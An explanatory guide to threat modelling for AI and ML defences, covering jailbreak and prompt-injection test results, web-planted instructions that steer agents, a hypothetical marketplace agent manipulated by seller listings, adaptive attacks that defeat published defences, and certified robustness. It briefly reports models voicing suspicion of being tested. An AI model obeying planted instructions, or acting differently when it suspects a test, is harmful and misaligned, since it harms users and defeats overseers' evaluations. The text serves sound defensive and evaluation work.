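| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information for two dual-use questions |

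The card also shows why a threat model must specify which parts of a system an attacker faces. On single harmful requests, the model gave a harmless reply 94.67% of the time on its own and 99.53% of the time in Anthropic's consumer app, which adds written safety instructions. Harmful replies were about 11 times as common without those instructions. Neither figure includes the classifiers that normally screen Fable's conversations.

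A limit on testing time can mislead because real attackers far outnumber testers. Before the June launch of Fable 5, more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). A thousand users together reach 1,000 hours in a single hour. Three weeks later, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak had prompted US export controls, and that a new classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases. That jailbreak wasn't necessarily universal, so the earlier statement may have been true, but it was a poor guide to whether someone would soon find a serious jailbreak.

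In November, Anthropic kept the two levels of access for the next version, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and the company considers its safeguards equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fewer blocks help honest users, but the figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests get through. The new models also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did. This weakens any safety case that, like the one by Clymer and colleagues, depends on a model behaving in tests as it does in use.

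In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the new model can't replace a weapons specialist, but objects that the company doesn't make clear what result would have changed its mind. The objection is fair because, although naming an attacker makes a safety claim specific, outsiders can refute the claim only if they also know which result would count against it.

OpenAI limits who can attack as well as what they can do. It planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a group of testers first. Vetting doesn't stop dishonest insiders or people using stolen accounts, so the company still has to monitor approved users. OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. To use this comparison in a threat model, a customer would also need to know the attacks' success rate, the number of attempts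 and the kind of attacker.

### Prompt injection in the laboratory

Anthropic gives those details for a test that Gray Swan, a security company, built from its public attack competitions. The test has 37 scenarios and 1,804 planted instructions meant to cause serious harm, such as stealing data or moving money. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
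|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The attack success rate at 15 attempts was 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. These results suggest that newer models are harder to attack, at least with a fixed set of attacks. If attempts against Fable 5 were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 8.6% of the time instead of 6.5%, so some scenarios are probably easier to attack than others. For Fable 5.1, the rate at 15 attempts was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen and close to zero for other tasks, so a company that offers a screen-operating agent should use the 4.1% figure.

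The test measures transfer attacks, so its figures are hard to apply to a determined attacker. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models, and Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors hadn't targeted. Anthropic acknowledges that models usually do worse against attacks tailored to them. On the other hand, the Claude models ran without the extra protections against prompt injection that many of Anthropic's products include.

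The limit of 15 attempts also doesn't fit an attacker who plants instructions in a web page. If 10,000 agents read the page and 0.1% obey, the attacker succeeds ten times on average. Results would vary widely around that average, since most planted texts would never work and a good one might work repeatedly. An attacker can find a good one by practising on their own copy of a public agent, where failures have little consequence and alert nobody.

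### Prompt injection in real use

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site owners had placed 81% of them. Another 18% were in content that others had supplied, such as job adverts, and 2% were in users' comments. Finds from two other search services raised the total to 15,387, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of these.

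Many of the instructions served purposes that laboratory tests leave out. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to promote or attack somebody's reputation. In April 2026, Google reported a similar mixture after its own search for such instructions, mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

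To find out whether real instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 language models 100 of the pages, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 0.6% for closed commercial models and 4.2% for small open ones. Small models given only the page's plain text had the highest rate, 8%.

The format made a large difference across all the models. With plain text, they obeyed in 3.9% of runs. With a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, they obeyed in 1.1%, probably because the structure showed which text the page's author had hidden from readers. With raw server responses, the rate was 0.2%, but about a quarter of those runs failed, mostly because the input was too long. A team building an agent can therefore reduce its risk by preprocessing pages, without changing the model. Recognising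 an attack isn't enough to resist it, since in six runs models pointed out the planted instruction and obeyed it anyway.

These rates aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's. The web pages could cause little more than a bad summary, and most of the people who wrote them had probably never tested them on a model. Competitors in the laboratory were trying to cause serious harm, and Gray Swan kept only attacks that had already succeeded. The laboratory figures are therefore a better guide to what a skilled attacker could do, while the web figures are a better guide to what an agent will ordinarily encounter.

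Like the phishing logs, the web studies find attackers who are easy to notice and can miss the rest. Both searches began with known phrases, so they would miss disguised instructions. Neither covered private email or most social media, and both could also miss planted text that a site shows only to AI agents. Other reports suggest that there are attacks these searches could miss. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, presents cases observed in real use, and Khodayari and colleagues describe some of them as disguised. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at Forcepoint, another security company, found working traps on public sites.

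Google's count of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The increase started from a small number, so it is weak evidence of a trend. But Google expects more and better attacks, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to carry out attacks.

### A shopping agent for the marketplace

Suppose the invented marketplace offers buyers an agent that reads listings and places orders. A buyer who jailbreaks it gains little, because public assistants can provide far more information. Retraining a copy of its model at home doesn't change the one on the site. The main attacker is a seller whose listing contains an instruction telling agents to buy, and the seller gets another attempt with each agent that reads it.

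If 10,000 agents read the listing and 0.1% obey, the seller makes ten sales at 40 dollars each, or 400 dollars, from an account that cost 7 dollars in fees and labour. If the staff required buyers to confirm every order and nine in ten refused the unwanted item, the seller would still make one sale and a profit of 33 dollars. So the staff would also have to hold the seller's money long enough for the buyer to complain.

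## Running the tests and revising the threat model

An attack on a filter can fail because the filter is strong or because the tester attacked it badly. The attack's success rate is low in either case, and researchers have often credited the defence when the attack was weak. The staff of the hypothetical marketplace therefore have to check their tests as well as their filter.

### Attacks designed for the defence

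In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Carlini and colleagues consider testing with such attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. Researchers tuned the standard attacks against older defences, so a new defence may stop those attacks by accident. For instance, it may mask the gradient that an attack follows without removing any of the inputs that fool the model.

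In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with perfect knowledge. Seven relied on denying the attacker a usable gradient. The researchers defeated six of those completely and one partially, while keeping to each paper's own threat model.

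The attacks were fairly simple. Some defences cleaned the image with a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. The attack ran that step normally but computed the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged, which is nearly true of a good cleaning step. Other defences altered the image at random, so the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. Adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, didn't depend on hiding gradients, and its accuracy under attack stayed at 47% on CIFAR-10.

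Language-model defences later failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers gave the attacker large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much work that would take, so their figures are a poor guide to what somebody with two attempts would achieve.

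*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) is the most recent comparable re-evaluation. It covers nine defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing faces in a classifier's training data. An existing attack recovered substantially more private information after simple changes, such as a different loss function and a tenfold higher learning rate.

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who alters one product photograph on a web-shop page so that a shopping agent picks the wrong product. They cite an earlier study of similar attacks, called PRAC, in which compressing the input as a JPEG cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attacker designed the change to survive compression, the rate rose to 53.3%.

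Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. This is compatible with limiting an attacker's knowledge to what real sellers know, because sellers can adapt without knowing any parameters. For example, if the site rejects a photograph, the seller can cover more of the knife. The staff can give testers the same rules, feedback and number of attempts as a seller, and let them adapt within those limits.

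### When a stronger attacker does worse

Suppose one attacker can do everything that another can, and more. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so its best result can't be worse. If a test shows the stronger attacker doing worse, which is called a hardness inversion, the test is incomplete.

Suppose the staff test a new filter on 100 photographs of banned goods and get these invented results. Each attacker can do everything that the attackers above can do:

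| Attacker | Photographs that pass the filter |
|---|---|
| Submits the photographs unaltered | 5 |
| Also changes pixels by up to 4/255, guided by queries | 31 |
| Also knows the filter's parameters | 12 |
| Also changes pixels by up to 16/255 | 14 |

The fall from 31 to 12 is a hardness inversion. The attacker who knows the parameters could ignore them and send the same 31 photographs, so 12 can't be the true figure. The filter is probably masking its gradient.

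The staff should also count successes photograph by photograph, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. If the four tests together got 36 different photographs through, the strongest attacker's result is at least 36, even though no single test got more than 31 through.

*Keep It Real* (2025) reports that one attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 left a defended model with 69% accuracy, while another with half that budget left it with 42%. The first attack used about 2,000 hours of GPU time, so a test that uses a lot of compute isn't necessarily strong.

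Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, most of which are hardness inversions:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's internals does better than one with full access.
- Random changes fool the model where gradient-based attacks fail.
- A much larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs.

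Some scores are impossible for any defence to achieve. For example, an attacker with an l∞ budget of half the brightness range can turn any photograph into a plain grey rectangle, so no model can do better than guessing.

A test can also be weak without producing an inversion if every attack stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether more attacks succeed. The robust accuracy first reported for logit pairing collapsed under a longer attack within the same budget. The staff can apply the same idea to human testers. If testers get 22 items past the filter in their first ten hours and 9 more in the next ten, they haven't found all the weaknesses. The staff could also have the testers attack an old filter that sellers are known to have beaten, because testers who can't beat it won't reveal much about the new one.

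Comparisons between attackers are valid only when one can do everything the other can. An expert with two attempts may do worse than a novice with ten, and that isn't an inversion. Small differences, such as the one between 12 and 14 in the table, could also be due to chance.

### What a certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks because it is a mathematical guarantee. For a particular input x and budget r, it guarantees that

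> f(x + d) = f(x) for every change d with ‖d‖ ≤ r.

A certificate covers every attack within the budget, including ones nobody has invented. The lack of a certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the certification method may have failed to find a proof.

Randomised smoothing is a certification method that works with almost any classifier. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and uses the label that the model gives most often. If that label wins a share p of the noisy copies and the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified l2 budget is

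> r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5, a label that wins 61% of the copies has a certified budget of 0.14, and one that wins 90% has a budget of 0.64. The system estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that this method certified 70% of ImageNet photographs with a budget of 0.14 and 2,000 model runs per photograph. Only 56% of the photographs were both certified and correctly labelled, so about one certificate in five guaranteed a wrong label.

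A budget of 0.14 is also tiny. Spread evenly over a standard 224-by-224 colour photograph, it allows each colour value to shift by less than a tenth of one brightness step. Moving a small black-and-white picture sideways by one pixel, as in the earlier example, is a change 70 times the size of that budget. Putting a towel over a knife is also far outside any such budget. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, note that ordinary certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

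Cullen and colleagues also warn that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already altered the input. A filter that called every photograph "permitted" would earn a certificate for every upload. Their criticism is slightly overstated if it suggests that certificates have no security value. If an attacker can't exceed the budget, a certificate for the altered photograph guarantees that the original would have received the same label. That guarantee would be useful for a system such as the printed ballots, where attackers may have to keep their changes small.

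Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a certificate that needs only one model run after the label has been chosen, but its guarantee applies only on average, so it still holds if attackers change the label of up to 5% of inputs. This would be too weak for the marketplace. Only 0.1% of its uploads show banned goods, so the guarantee could hold even if attackers changed the label of every one of those. It also assumes that the original inputs come from the same distribution as a calibration sample, but sellers choose their own photographs.

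### Why the strongest attack depends on the threat model

Testers who can't prove robustness have to choose attacks, and no single attack is best for every purpose. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, took well-known attacks apart and recombined the pieces into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ranked these on seven datasets, including images, network traffic and malware, and counted computing time as part of the attacker's cost:

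> cost = size of the change + θ × computing time.

The weight θ is zero for an attacker with free computing power and larger for one in a hurry. Suppose one attack needs a change of 0.2 and takes 0.5 units of time, while another needs a change of 0.3 and takes 0.1 units. Adding θ times the time to the size of the change gives the first attack a lower total than the second when θ = 0 (0.2 against 0.3), but a higher one when θ = 1 (0.7 against 0.4).

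None of the 576 attacks was best at every level of attacker effort, and rankings changed with the norm, the data and the model. In one comparison on handwritten digits, the ten best attacks on an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 against an adversarially trained one. A company that tests a new, more robust filter using only the attacks that worked best on its old one could therefore badly overestimate the new filter's robustness.

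Some rankings did carry over between datasets. For l∞ attacks, the ranking on digits was almost the same as on pictures of clothing, and the rankings on two network-intrusion datasets were also very similar. But the ranking on CIFAR-10 photographs did not predict the ranking on any other dataset. All of these attackers had perfect knowledge and made norm-limited changes, so the marketplace can't use the study to predict whether a towel works better than bad lighting. The staff have to try both on each filter.

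### The marketplace's finished threat model

The staff can now put the results of the earlier steps on one page. They should also write the pass mark there, so that they choose it before they see any test results. All the entries are invented.

| Entry | Marketplace photo filter |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep banned goods off the site; each listing that gets through does about $200 of damage |
| Main attacker | A seller of banned goods who wants to make a profit |
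| Likely methods | Cover part of the item, photograph it again after a rejection, copy other sellers' tricks |
| Action space | Any photograph made with a phone and a free editing app in which four out of five people can name the item |
| Knowledge | Perfect for the list of banned goods; limited for the shrinking step, model design and training photographs; zero for the parameters and scores |
| Attempts | Two per account, but one seller may open several accounts |
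| Attacker's costs | $5 per account; labour counts as free |
| Rest of the system | Account check, shrinking step, publishing rule and reviewers; the edit page runs the filter on every new photograph |
| Less likely attackers | A seller who computes pixel changes; a competitor who spreads doctored photographs |
| Strong attacker | Has the filter's parameters and unlimited practice on a copy |
| Test data | Ordinary, shifted and attacked photographs, with separate results |
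| The filter fails if | More than 35 of 100 disguised items are still on sale after a day, or it wrongly flags more than 1.5% of ordinary permitted photographs |
| Not covered | False identities, bribed reviewers, code words and private messages, which need their own threat models |
| Owner | Head of marketplace safety; review every six months or after a listed event |

### Reporting one result per attacker

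A single robustness score would hide most of what this page specifies. The staff should instead report each attacker separately and include the effort behind each result. Suppose testers try to sell 100 banned items through the real site, cancelling any orders that buyers place. The invented results for the present filter are:

| Attacker | Knowledge | Attempts per item | Labour | Items past the filter | Items still on sale after a day |
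|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller who uses ordinary photographs | Public rules | 2 | 2 minutes per item | 3 | 2 |
| Seller who disguises the item | Public rules and sellers' tips | 2 | 20 minutes per item | 52 | 31 |
| The same seller with four accounts | Public rules and sellers' tips | 8 | 1 hour per item | 71 | 45 |
| Strong attacker | The filter's parameters | Unlimited on a copy, then 2 | 3 days once, then seconds per item | 97 | 60 |

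The last column matters most to buyers because, as the tests on commercial cars showed, success against a model alone can be a poor predictor of success against the whole product. The filter narrowly meets its pass mark of 35. With 100 items, a result of 31 is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 41%, so the staff should test more items before relying on it. They should also report the wrongly flagged photographs next to this table, since a filter that flags everything would stop every attacker listed.

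The strong attacker's result shows how much worse things would get if the staff were wrong about what sellers know. Here the number of items on sale would rise from 31 to 60, so the parameters are worth keeping secret. The staff shouldn't average this result with the others, because that would treat an unlikely attacker as a common one.

The threat model needs to describe carefully how many attempts the attacker gets. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker can query the defended agent for up to 10 rounds and see its responses, but has to start afresh for each page and each defence. Starting afresh each time would make the marketplace look too safe, because its sellers share what they learn. The same benchmark counts an attack against a defence that raises alarms as successful only if the harmful action comes before the first alarm.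 The staff could likewise count a listing that sells within an hour as a success for the seller, even if a reviewer removes it later that day.

Gaps in testing also belong in the report. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests a stack of language-model defences against attackers who know the defences, and names the one defence for which the budget didn't allow an adaptive attack. Leaving a result blank is more honest than reporting one from a weak test.

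### Events that should reopen the threat model

A six-monthly review is too slow for some changes. The staff should reopen the document when any of these events occurs:

| Event | Example at the marketplace | What to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Someone posts the filter's parameters, or those of a very similar model | Treat the strong attacker as a likely one |
| A new component | The shopping agent starts comparing product photographs | Redraw the system and look for new attackers |
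| A fall in attack cost | Accounts become cheaper, or someone sells a tool that beats photo filters | Recalculate whether attacks pay |
| A change in logged behaviour | The same faint pattern appears in photographs from unrelated accounts | Inspect samples and add the new method to the tests |
| A new kind of user | The site opens in another country or lets companies upload in bulk | Collect new test data and reconsider the attempt limit |

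An attacker can also use published weights from a model other than the marketplace's own. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks built on one robust model can work on others made robust in similar ways, even if the attacker never queries them. A company that adopts a popular robust model may therefore become vulnerable when somebody breaks a related one.

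A new component can also make an old attack relevant again. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used public models and a technique known for years to compute small changes to images, then showed the images to commercial models that answer questions about pictures. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get sexual content past a safety filter, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models. They also made shopping assistants recommend a product of the attacker's choice. A knife seller has easier options than this. The small-perturbation setting would be a much better fit for a watch seller who wants the marketplace's agent to prefer one listing, because the photograph must still look normal to buyers.

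Attacks can get cheaper even if nothing changes at the marketplace. In the published version of the AutoAdvExBench study, Carlini and colleagues report that their strongest group of AI agents broke 37% of the defences in real research code. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent designed new attack algorithms, which outperformed published ones on language models and worked across several models and tasks. *Claudini* proposes making attacks by AI agents the minimum standard for testing a defence. This is reasonable for the strong attacker's line, because such tests will only get cheaper, but the other lines still need people testing with knives and towels.

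Changes in the logs are harder to interpret. If the number of correctly flagged photographs fell from 950 a day to 700, sellers might have given up or might have found a way past the filter. The staff would have to check a sample of the photographs that passed to find out which.

### Ownership and outside checks

One named person should own the threat model and have the authority to delay a new filter that fails its tests. This person shouldn't lead the team that builds the filter, because people who have spent months on a defence struggle to attack it wholeheartedly. The builders, reviewers and fraud investigators should supply the facts, and each should be able to ask for a revision.

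An outside judge needs a working copy of the system. Carlini and colleagues mention that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as they spent evaluating them. They urge researchers to publish their code and the exact model they tested. For the marketplace, publishing the filter would give every seller the strong attacker's knowledge, so it should give the judge access under a confidentiality agreement instead. The judge could then:

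1. check that the staff wrote the threat model and the pass mark before running the tests
2. repeat a random sample of the reported attacks, including the failed ones
3. look for hardness inversions in the full results
4. spend a fixed number of days attacking the site within the stated limits
5. compare the stated attackers with recent logs and complaints.

The staff and the judge should agree in advance on what each outcome would mean, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does in its test protocol. Agreeing in advance protects the defender from an unfair standard. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack can count as a success after breaking one version of one model in favourable conditions, while people expect a defence to hold everywhere.

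The filter has failed if the judge keeps 50 of 100 disguised items on sale with two attempts per item. If that takes 20 attempts per item, the filter has not failed the test, but the staff have to find out whether a real seller could make that many.
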